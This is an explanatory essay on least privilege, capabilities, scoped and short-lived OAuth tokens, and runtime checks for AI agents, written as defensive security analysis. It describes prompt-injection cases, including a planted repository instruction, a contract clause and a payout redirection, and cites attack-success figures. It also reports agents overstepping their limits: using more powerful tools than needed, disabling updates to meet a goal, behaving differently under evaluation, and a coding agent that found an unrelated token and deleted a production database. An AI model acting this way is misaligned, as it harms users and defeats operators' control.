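# Least privilege, scoped credentials and earned autonomy for AI agents

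## What permissions do for an AI agent, and why they are hard to set

An AI agent is a language model that works on computer systems for a person by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any operation that software outside the model makes available to it, such as searching an inbox or running a command. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find recent emails about an event, summarise them and save the summary to a file. The agent searches the mail, reads the results, writes the summary and saves it, choosing each step after it has the result of the previous one.

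The model itself only produces text. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), it receives a list of tool definitions and writes a structured request for one of them. A host program executes the request and returns the result, which may influence what the model does next. Many agents now work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Under MCP, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the host requests a list of tools from a server and then sends calls to it. The service that carries out the action, such as a mail provider, accepts a call only if it comes with a valid credential, which is a secret or signed object that lets its holder use certain permissions. A token is a credential that a server issues.

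That last step is a good place to set limits because the service runs ordinary code. Developers can train a model never to delete a database, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that such training gives only a statistical assurance, and that an attacker can exploit the one case in a hundred where the training fails. A database server rejects every request that lacks a valid credential, regardless of the model's input or chosen action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, therefore treats an agent's privileges as directly determining the risk it can introduce.

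### Permission, credential and effective authority

Suppose a programmer connects an agent to her mailbox and her repositories on GitHub, a service that stores code. A permission is an allowed operation on a resource, such as reading the issues (bug reports and requests) of one repository or sending mail from her address. A credential is what the agent's software presents to use permissions, and one credential may carry many.

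Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, work through the GitHub half of this example. If the programmer connects with an older type of token that covers every repository she can access, the agent can use about 40 tools in all of them, including 16 that can write. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two of those tools, both read-only, and no access to any other repository.

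Effective authority is wider still. It includes everything the agent can cause to happen, through its own credentials or through tools that hold credentials, and some of this won't appear on any list of what the programmer granted. For example, if her company automatically releases any code that lands in a certain repository, an agent with permission to write there can change the live product. If other services send password-reset links to her mailbox, an agent that can read the mail and open web pages may be able to get into those accounts too.

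Permissions that are acceptable separately can also be harmful in combination. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The user was entitled to do each of those things separately. A token restricted to reading the one public repository would have prevented the attack, but it would also have kept the agent from doing the next task, fixing a broken build, which needs permission to write code.

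### Least privilege, and why organisations settled for roles

Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its present job needs. Its classic statement is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. It requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (original pages reproduced for a university course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Saltzer and Schroeder mainly wanted to limit damage from accident or error, and secondarily from deliberate misuse. They also noted that if few programs hold a privilege, an investigator has few to audit when something goes wrong.

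A small program's "job" is a single function, but an employee's is a set of tasks that changes from hour to hour, and no administrator could rewrite a nurse's access before each patient. Organisations therefore attached permissions to roles. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) argues that roles simplify administration because what a pharmacist or a bank teller needs to do changes slowly. An administrator can define the role once, add people when they arrive and remove them when they leave. NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* describes the alternative, a separate access list for each user, as costly and prone to error. NIST also cites an estimate by the research firm RTI International that, by 2010, most users in enterprises of 500 people or more worked under role-based control.

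If the tasks in a job need the permission sets P₁, P₂, … Pₙ, the role has to contain all of them, and during any one task the permissions outside that task's set go unused. The role's permissions are standing permissions, meaning that the holder has them all the time, whether or not the current task uses them. Task-based permission would grant Pᵢ for task i and withdraw it afterwards. The extra permissions have been tolerable with people, largely because people leave them alone. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and they observe that excess authority persists because its holders never exercise most of it.

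### Where agents strain the compromise

An agent has no job description to build a role from, only a request in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast it with a phone app, whose developer knows what the app is for and can pick its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab (another code-hosting service) that the work is finished should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. Even the request may not show which permissions the agent needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may discover which resource it needs only after examining an intermediate result. Whoever grants the permissions has to leave room for that discovery while still limiting what the agent can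 do as a result.

Agents also read text that strangers wrote, and they may act on it. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows. An agent may have permission to read an inbox, which Surapani and colleagues note is also a source of hostile instructions. Filtering out every instruction would not work, because an agent learns how to use a tool from its documentation, which is also text from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues regard how to tell a harmful injection from a useful adjustment of the task as an open research problem.

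Ferraiolo and Kuhn made it a basic feature of roles that users could not pass on their access at their own discretion. A doctor may prescribe, for example, but may not authorise a nurse to do so. A user who launches an agent under her own login comes close to breaking this rule. She also gives the agent rights that she may have accumulated over years and forgotten. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) summarises a survey by the access-management vendor Delinea in which this pattern appears. People mostly leave surplus permissions unused, but agents may be more likely to use them. In tests that Parkinson and colleagues cite, covering 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than the task required in over 30% of cases.

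Finally, permissions are hard to set because agents act quickly. An employee who misuses a permission works slowly enough that colleagues have some chance of noticing, but an agent can make its next call as soon as the previous one returns. Organisations are also removing the human approvals that would slow agents down. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, apparently by the vendor Illumio, in which 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

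### Error, injection and a bad goal

Permissions have to limit harm from three sources, and they do so without anyone having to know which one is responsible. The simplest is honest error. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* describes a survey by the password company 1Password in which one IT manager reported that an agent had pulled data from the wrong system because its access was too broad. Staff took a while to trace the faulty reports back to the agent. If its access had been narrower, its request for that data would have been refused.

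Prompt injection is the second source. The GitHub attack shows its usual form, in which the agent's own aims don't change, but an outsider can use its permissions for as long as the planted text influences the agent.

The third is a goal that is bad in itself or has become so. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical case of an agent whose task is to maximise a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because they require a reboot, which meets its stated objective but defeats the purpose behind it.

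Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour or goals after deployment, away from what its owners assessed when they gave it its permissions. It differs from misalignment that was present from the start, though the two can look alike from outside. If the uptime agent installed updates faithfully for six months and began blocking them after a change of model, it drifted. If it would have blocked updates on its first day, given the occasion, its goal was wrong all along and the assessment missed it. The six good months are an accurate record of how a drifted agent behaved at the time, but they may have been misleading from the beginning if the agent was misaligned throughout. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A better assessment before granting permissions could in principle catch the original misalignment, but it could at most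 predict drift.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is also relevant here. The system must check every access to every object, and designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since authority may have changed in between. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of changes to the access rules, but a permission based on a past assessment of an agent is also a remembered result, and under drift the agent itself has changed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and email, whose permissions the organisation evaluated only at deployment. An attacker who later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access and uses it to approve payments. This agent was hijacked and had not drifted, but a drifted agent could have misused the same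 outdated permissions.

### What determines the harm between reviews

However an agent comes to act badly, the damage it does before a person steps in depends on what it can reach, how long it keeps that reach, how fast it acts and whether anyone can undo the effect. A crude bound puts these together. Let r be the number of calls the agent makes in an hour, T the hours between its first bad call and the moment somebody or something stops it, and L the largest loss, after any possible repair, that a single call within its effective authority can cause. Then

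harm ≤ r × T × L

Permissions mainly reduce T and L. A hypothetical agent that makes 60 calls an hour and runs unnoticed for a day makes 1,440 calls. If its credential expires after fifteen minutes and nobody renews it, T falls and the agent makes only 15. Restricting its access from every repository to one repository's issue list lowers L, as does withholding irreversible operations.

The terms are less interchangeable than the multiplication suggests. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user, and could not undo the removal. When a single call can do all the damage, as it did here, shortening T barely reduces the risk, and the only useful limit is to deny the agent that call or require a person to approve it.

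Combinations of permissions complicate L, because reading a private file and posting to a public page may each be harmless unless the same agent does both. T is also longer than it looks. Parkinson and colleagues note that information stays in an agent's working context after the agent loses permission to read it. Zhou and Zhang add that a queued message can outlive the approval behind it, and that an agent can continue a delegated task after the agent that assigned it has changed its plan. When a credential expires, it stops new calls to the service, but earlier calls may still have effects.

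Figures on how organisations set these quantities come mostly from vendors that sell access controls, and are based on what staff say about their own employers. In the Delinea survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when its session ended, and respondents often needed a day or longer to detect the last time an agent exceeded its intended scope. Among the developers 1Password surveyed, 40% gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, as Help Net Security reports, 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. This gap is a reason to distrust general assurances and give more weight to answers about specific mechanisms, such as whether access ends with the session.

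Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that organisations put off tightening a new agent's permissions because it is hard to define what the agent should be allowed to do and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. They mean to do it once they understand the agent better, but in his experience they rarely do. His explanation fits the history of roles fairly well.

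## Capabilities: references that carry the right to act

When a program tries to open a file, most systems check whether the program's account is on an access control list, which is kept with the file and names the accounts that may read or write it. In a capability system, the program instead presents a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The system does not need to know which account the program is using, because holding the capability entitles the program to act.

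Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. Each cell lists what that user may do with that file. An access list is one column, and a user's capabilities are one row. Miller and colleagues argue that the two differ once programs run, although many people have concluded that they are interchangeable because the columns together hold the same information as the rows. A capability both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, whereas under access lists a program refers to a file by a name that anyone can type and that conveys no right to the file.

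Access lists also divide rights less finely than capabilities do. An administrator has to know in advance which names to put on a list, so the names are usually those of accounts, and every program a user starts has all the rights of her account. For example, the access list on a mailbox may have an entry for the programmer who owns it, but it has none for the agent she started this morning to sort her newsletters. A capability system can give each running program its own rights, even if the program runs for only a few seconds.

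According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966 in a design for a hypothetical operating system, although some earlier machines had addressed memory in a similar way. Their design gave each computation a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to one object and specified the permitted operations, such as reading a segment of memory. A program referred to an object by its position on this list, so it could not name an object outside the list.

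### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy tells it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story". Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and stored them in a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records.

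Customers could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One customer typed the name of the billing file. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, so the operating system opened the file, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority. It was supposed to use its own licence for the statistics and the customer's rights for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which applied when it requested a file. Miller and colleagues call such authority ambient, meaning that a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone entitled to pass, so that nobody chooses a key.

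Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. By the time Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

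In a capability system, the engineers would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file alone. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler would write each kind of output using the matching capability. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not make the compiler write to it by typing its name.

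### The same accident with an agent

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract. The agent delegates the formatting to a second agent, the worker. A clause planted in the contract tells the reader to first send all the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. If the worker has general network access, it can obey. Whoever planted the clause supplies a name, the web address, as Tymshare's customer did, and the worker supplies the right to use it.

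In DelegateGuard, the worker holds a capability that covers the contract text, the operations needed for formatting, and one destination, which is the reply to the user. The web address in the clause is only text and grants no permission. When the worker proposes to send something there, a monitor outside the model finds no such destination in the capability and refuses, but the user still receives the summary.

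An agent can also be a confused deputy for the person it serves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. A filter for hidden instructions wouldn't catch this, because the request was genuine and no document was poisoned.

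### Weakening a capability and switching it off

Attenuation means making a weaker credential from a stronger one before passing it on. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the rule as it comes down from capability theory: a holder may derive a weaker capability to delegate, but never a stronger one. In DelegateGuard, a capability has a purpose, a set of data labels, a set of operations, a set of destinations, and a number that limits further delegation. Whoever receives a delegated capability gets a subset of each set and a smaller number. If D is the set of permitted destinations in the contract example, then

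D(worker) ⊆ D(first agent) ⊆ D(user's original grant)

and no chain of delegations, however long, can add the outside address.

Taking a right back is harder, because nobody can remove a capability from a program that holds it. The usual method is to use an intermediary. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Alice wants to let Bob use a resource called Carol for a while. She creates a forwarder that relays messages to Carol, and gives Bob a capability for the forwarder instead of her own capability for Carol. She keeps the ability to turn the forwarder off. When she does, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer gives him access to Carol. If Bob has passed it to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment, even if Alice doesn't know that Ted exists.

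DelegateGuard gets a similar effect from a central table. When the user cancels a task, the monitor marks the user's original grant and everything derived from it as revoked. This matters because a worker agent may start a queued job after the cancellation. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a fixed list of permitted destinations in five such cases. The list allowed all five transmissions because the destination was still on it, while DelegateGuard refused them all.

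### Two old objections

For decades, textbooks and papers repeated that capabilities could not be revoked and that capability systems could not confine information. The forwarder makes revocation possible. Miller and colleagues trace it to David Redell's 1974 thesis, so it was not a late addition.

The argument about confinement goes back to a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert. Suppose Bob may read secrets, Alice may not, and both may read a public area of memory. Alice also has a capability to write in the public area, and she stores that capability there as if it were ordinary data. Bob reads it and can then copy secrets into the public area, where Alice can read them. Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but point out that it holds only if programs can move capabilities wherever they can move data. In most capability systems, including KeyKOS, the operating system Hardy worked on, these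 are separate operations, and the designer can permit one without the other. Alice also needs a capability for Bob before she can pass him anything, so withholding that capability is enough to prevent the transfer.

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro explain that the supposed proofs went wrong because they were based on the assumption that a system controls access only by rearranging who holds which right. This assumption leaves out what programs such as the forwarder can do in between.

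In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, Jerry Leichter, quoted in a reply by Bill Frantz (2015), said the paper made excellent points but "cheats a bit", because it met each complaint with an extension to the basic model. Peter Gutmann (2015) objected in the same discussion that carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost any myth. These objections are weak when applied to revocation, which is an old technique that working systems use. They are more serious for agents, because most of the credentials agents carry, including the OAuth tokens that web services issue, are strings of characters that an agent can paste into an email. Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's attack works where a system cannot distinguish a capability from data, so a design that uses strings needs further protection against copying.

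### When the holder is a language model

Hardy's fix works only if the compiler uses the statistics capability for statistics and the customer's capability for debugging output, a choice the programmer makes once, in code. Miller and colleagues note that a program holding several capabilities must keep track of what each is for, and that it can still become a confused deputy if it just tries them all.

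A language model chooses which capability to use at every step, after reading text that strangers may have written. Even if all its capabilities are legitimate, it may use one for the wrong request because of a prompt injection or because its behaviour has drifted. Older systems trusted the holder to protect its credentials and weaken them before passing them on. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) concludes that this assumption fails for language models, so software outside the model has to make those decisions.

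Common agent frameworks leave much of this to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools and, in Stripe's case, to payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent sees, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its account number or amount, is allowed. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a well-formed call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on a list written by the operator.

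That list has to come from a source the model cannot influence. If the model helps to write it, even before deployment, an injection that corrupts the call can corrupt the list too. With an independent list, the checker works the same way whether the bad call came from an injection, a flaw planted in training or something else, so the approach is relevant to drift. Mellafe Zuvic also cites sandbox tests in which 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for 15 flagship models. A company that moves an agent to a cheaper model may therefore depend more on the check.

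### AgentCap: from policy to token to gateway

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues and checks capabilities outside the model for every tool an agent reaches through MCP, following a policy that people write before deployment. The paper's sample rule for sending money from a bank account permits two purposes, paying a bill and sending a payment. It requires the agent to hold a valid capability for reading the balance and to have a trust score of at least 0.8. The resulting capability lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

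When the agent proposes a payment, it also declares a purpose. A policy engine checks the rule and looks for forbidden combinations with capabilities the agent already holds. This is one way to handle permissions that are harmless separately but harmful together. The engine also checks where the agent got the recipient's details. It refuses the payment if the account number appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction record the agent has read, but can allow it if the user named the same recipient in her request.

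The engine then signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of calls. Just before the call reaches the tool, a separate gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token is still valid, has calls left, and matches the requested action and the agent presenting it. Because the token works only for the agent it names, it is of little use to anyone else if it leaks into an email. The declared purpose gives weaker protection, since the model writes it and can misstate it. It only ties the token to a use that the policy already allows.

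Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases. The researchers ran each model on the same cases with and without AgentCap.

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with |
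|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

On tasks with no attack, AgentCap reduced completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points because it sometimes refused legitimate calls. It completed 78.35% of AgentDojo tasks without attacks, compared with 68.04% for Progent, a rival system in which the model generates the policy while running.

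These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so their results don't show how much outcomes vary by chance. They fixed their policies before testing, but wrote them using the tool definitions and descriptions of the user tasks, and a company rarely has a list of everything its staff will ask for. They also used the same attacks with and without AgentCap, so none was tailored to get round it. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to change what the agent said, which a check on tools cannot stop. Others used a tool argument that the policy did not protect, or came through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

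The sample rule, for example, protects the recipient of a payment but not the amount. An agent whose behaviour had drifted could pay the right supplier ten times too much and still pass every check.

AgentCap does adjust an agent's permissions according to its conduct. An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Each refused or anomalous call multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal call raises it by 1% of the remaining distance to 1. Three anomalies in a row bring the score to 0.274, below the threshold of 0.3 at which the system revokes all permissions and isolates the agent. After a single anomaly the score is 0.56, and the agent needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8 and send money again. Such slow recovery is sensible if refusals indicate misconduct, but a badly written policy also produces refusals, so an honest agent could lose its permissions because of the policy author's mistake.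 The score also falls only when a rule or label marks a call as wrong, so the inflated payment would count as normal and raise it.

### CaMeL: labels on data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in 2025. It uses "capability" in another sense, to mean a label attached to data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a design with two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, without reading any outside material. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts what the plan needs from emails and documents. Every extracted value carries a label recording where it came from and who may access it. A custom interpreter follows these labels as the plan runs and checks them against a policy before each tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*,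 2025).

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a contract and send the summary to the lawyer whose address appears in it. A planted clause cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model finishes writing the plan before the agent opens the contract. The clause could still lead the quarantined model to return a false address. That address would carry a label showing that it came from the contract, and the policy could block confidential text from being sent to it.

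In Hardy's sense, a capability gives its holder the right to do something, and a program without any capabilities can do nothing. A CaMeL label limits where a piece of data may go and what the system may use it for, but it doesn't give anyone a right. If the label has no restrictions, the data can go anywhere the plan sends it. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that labels alone do not record who holds a right, whether it came from a valid parent, or whether the user has withdrawn it.

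*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller, who worked for a security company proposing improvements, put task completion at 67% in mid-2025 and blamed many of the failures on rules that treated all untrusted data as equally risky. They do not give an unprotected agent's score on the same tasks, so the figure does not show how much CaMeL reduced task completion. It also can't be compared with AgentCap's figure, which came from different models.

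Tallam and Miller also list the design's limitations. It roughly doubles the number of model calls, and each tool needs its own policy. Information can leak through the pattern of permitted actions. For example, if a plan fetches a web page a secret number of times, anyone who can read the page's access log can learn the number. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is benign and that the privileged model will turn it into a faithful plan. The second assumption matters more for drift, because labels on the data can't be used to detect a bad plan.

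Neither labels nor capabilities help when the agent has to send confidential material through a channel that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any monitor that ignores message content. If the monitor allows a harmless message from a given agent to a given destination, it must also allow a secret one with the same labels, because it cannot distinguish the two. In their 45 simulated attacks on a small open model, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 to 9, and all 9 occurred in a code-review task whose legitimate output was a public comment. They also tried a monitor that searched each message for the secret. It stopped every leak in a set of 26 attacks but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks required the agent to send the same information to someone entitled to it.

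## Short-lived, narrow tokens and how they are passed on

Most web services that agents use accept OAuth tokens. OAuth is a family of internet standards that lets a user give one program limited access to her account at another service without sharing her password. The program receives a token and sends it with each request. The token's scope is the set of operations and resources it is valid for. Its audience is the server that should accept it, and it stops working after its expiry time.

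OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012. Its successor, OAuth 2.1, gathers a decade of security fixes into one document but is still a draft. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which contains MCP's rules for tokens, builds on draft 13 of OAuth 2.1. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes the July 2026 revision of *Authorization* as still current in September.

### One token from issue to expiry

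Suppose an agent has to summarise the open issues in a repository called "website", which it reaches through an MCP server on the web. The host program around the model contains an MCP client that handles the tokens, so the model never needs to see them.

The client first sends its request without a token. The server rejects it with a response that shows where to find the authorization server, which asks users for consent and issues tokens. The response should also name the scope the request needs, such as permission to read files.

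The client then identifies itself, usually with a web address where its developer has published a description of the program. Every copy of the program can give the same address, so the address identifies the software and not the particular agent. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, from the security vendor Tigera, points out that the protocol still doesn't cover agent identity. A company that runs its own agents can do better, because its cloud platform can give each program it starts a short-lived signed statement of what the program is, so nobody has to store a password for it.

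Next, the client opens the user's browser at the authorization server and requests a scope and an audience. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for a token. Because someone could intercept the code, the client generates a random secret beforehand and sends only a hash of it, a kind of fingerprint, with the first request. The client then sends the secret itself when it exchanges the code, so someone who has only the code can't get a token. This check is called PKCE, and MCP clients must refuse to continue with an authorization server that doesn't support it.

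The client now repeats its original request with the token attached, and includes the token in every later request. Each time, the MCP server has to verify that the token is valid, has not expired and was issued for this server. The last of these, the audience check, matters because an agent may be connected to a dozen servers, any of which might be malicious or badly written. Without it, someone running a calendar server could use the tokens it receives to access the repository server. If the token is valid but its scope does not cover the request, the server refuses the request and names the missing scope.

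The token's life ends when it expires, or earlier if the user or an administrator revokes it.

### What a narrower scope removes

In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, the older type of token opens about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write. Suppose the programmer can access 25 repositories, and assume for simplicity that every tool works in each of them. The token then permits

40 × 25 = 1,000 combinations of tool and repository,

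of which 16 × 25 = 400 can change something. A newer type of GitHub token can be limited to reading one repository. It permits at most 24 combinations, none of which can write.

The broad token's access can also grow without anyone editing the token. If the programmer joins a project with another 25 repositories, the broad token then permits 2,000 combinations, while the narrow token still permits 24.

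Narrow tokens are rare. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that run when code changes) that found 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. A workflow follows a script written in advance, so its permissions should be much easier to work out than an agent's. Almost nobody had done so, which suggests that people accept the service's default scope.

### How long a leaked token works

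Tokens leak through log files, error reports and code that someone publishes by mistake. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server. It recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage but does not specify a lifetime.

Let ℓ be the token's lifetime, D the time until its owner notices the leak, and R the delay between the decision to revoke the token and the moment servers stop accepting it. If the thief copies the token just after issue,

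usable time = min(ℓ, D + R)

The table applies this to three token lifetimes. The detection times and revocation delays are illustrative, but organisations in the Delinea survey did often take about a day to notice that an agent had exceeded its scope.

| Token lifetime | Nobody notices | Owner notices after 24 hours, revocation takes 1 hour | Owner notices after 10 minutes, revocation takes 5 minutes |
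|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 90 days | 90 days | 25 hours | 15 minutes |

At one call a minute, a thief can make 5 calls with the five-minute token. With the 90-day token, the thief can make 1,500 calls if the owner takes a day to notice, and 129,600 if the owner never notices. Revoking the five-minute token makes no difference, because it expires before anyone can react.

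R depends on how servers check tokens. Some tokens are self-contained. The authorization server signs the scope, audience and expiry time, and any server can quickly verify the signature without contacting anyone. But a server that checks only the signature cannot detect that a token has been revoked. R is then as long as the token's remaining life, so the 90-day token in the table works for its full 90 days even if its owner notices the theft. Alternatively, the server can check each token with the authorization server, using *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, a standard published in 2015. Servers often save time by remembering the answer, and if they keep it for five minutes, R can be five minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies here, and a short lifetime limits how old the remembered answer can get.

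### Refresh tokens

A five-minute token would be a nuisance if the user had to log in again each time it expired. To avoid this, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens (the kind described so far) without involving the user. Refresh tokens often last for weeks or months.

If the client stores the access token and the refresh token in the same file, anyone who copies the file gets both. A thief with a 90-day refresh token can use it to get 25,920 five-minute access tokens, one after another, so the case in the first row of the table becomes the case in the third. The short lifetime still helps when only the access token leaks, such as through a server's log, but it gives almost no protection against someone who can read the client's storage. An agent that can read files on the same machine may have that access.

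One defence against stolen refresh tokens is rotation, which the Model Context Protocol requires for public clients, which are programs such as desktop applications that cannot keep a secret. Each time the client uses its refresh token, the authorization server issues a replacement and cancels the old one. If a thief uses the token first, the real client later presents a cancelled token, and the server can detect that the token was copied and revoke its replacements too. But an agent that has finished its task may never refresh again, and the thief can then keep renewing the stolen token without triggering this check.

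It is safer to keep the refresh token away from the agent. A separate program holds it, obtains short-lived access tokens and attaches them to approved requests. The agent's process and files then contain no credential that outlasts the task. The separate program becomes a valuable target for attackers, but it is ordinary code and doesn't follow instructions in the documents the agent reads.

### Binding a token to a key

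The tokens described so far are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The alternative is to bind the token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy is useless without the key.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (DPoP, 2023), a standard, does this with a pair of keys. The client keeps the private key and sends the public key to the authorization server, which puts a fingerprint of it into the token. With each request, the client sends a short statement signed with the private key, containing the address it is calling, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving server checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot sign a new statement, and cannot reuse an old one for a different address or at a later time. A standard from 2020 achieves a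 similar result with certificates that the client presents when it opens the encrypted connection.

Key binding fails if a thief takes the private key along with the token, so the key should be kept in hardware or in a separate program that signs requests without revealing it. Even then, someone who controls the client can get requests signed. A hijacked or drifting agent can always do this, because it is the legitimate holder of the token. Key binding therefore makes leaks much less dangerous but does not prevent misuse by the agent itself.

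The core MCP rules specify bearer tokens and do not require key binding. Developers who want bound tokens would have to add them through the protocol's optional extensions. Until they do, the main protection after a leak is the token's short lifetime.

### A domain token that deleted a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run reservations and payments. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one with customers' records. PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

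The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the code editor Cursor. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

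Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could delete anything else. He also claims that Railway's tokens could not be scoped. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disagrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment within a project. He says this token covered the whole account because the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

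The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted to restrict which operations it can perform. Of Railway's options, only the OAuth connection for outside applications is described as having detailed permissions by operation. A token limited to the staging environment would have saved the database. But a token for managing the live site's domains would need access to production, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that limiting it to production would have stopped it from deleting volumes there.

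A shorter lifetime would have helped only if the token had happened to expire before the agent searched for it, in which case the request would have failed. The agent needed only a single call, so any valid token with the same scope would have been enough, even one with a minute left. The missing protection was a token limited to domains, or a deletion that someone could undo.
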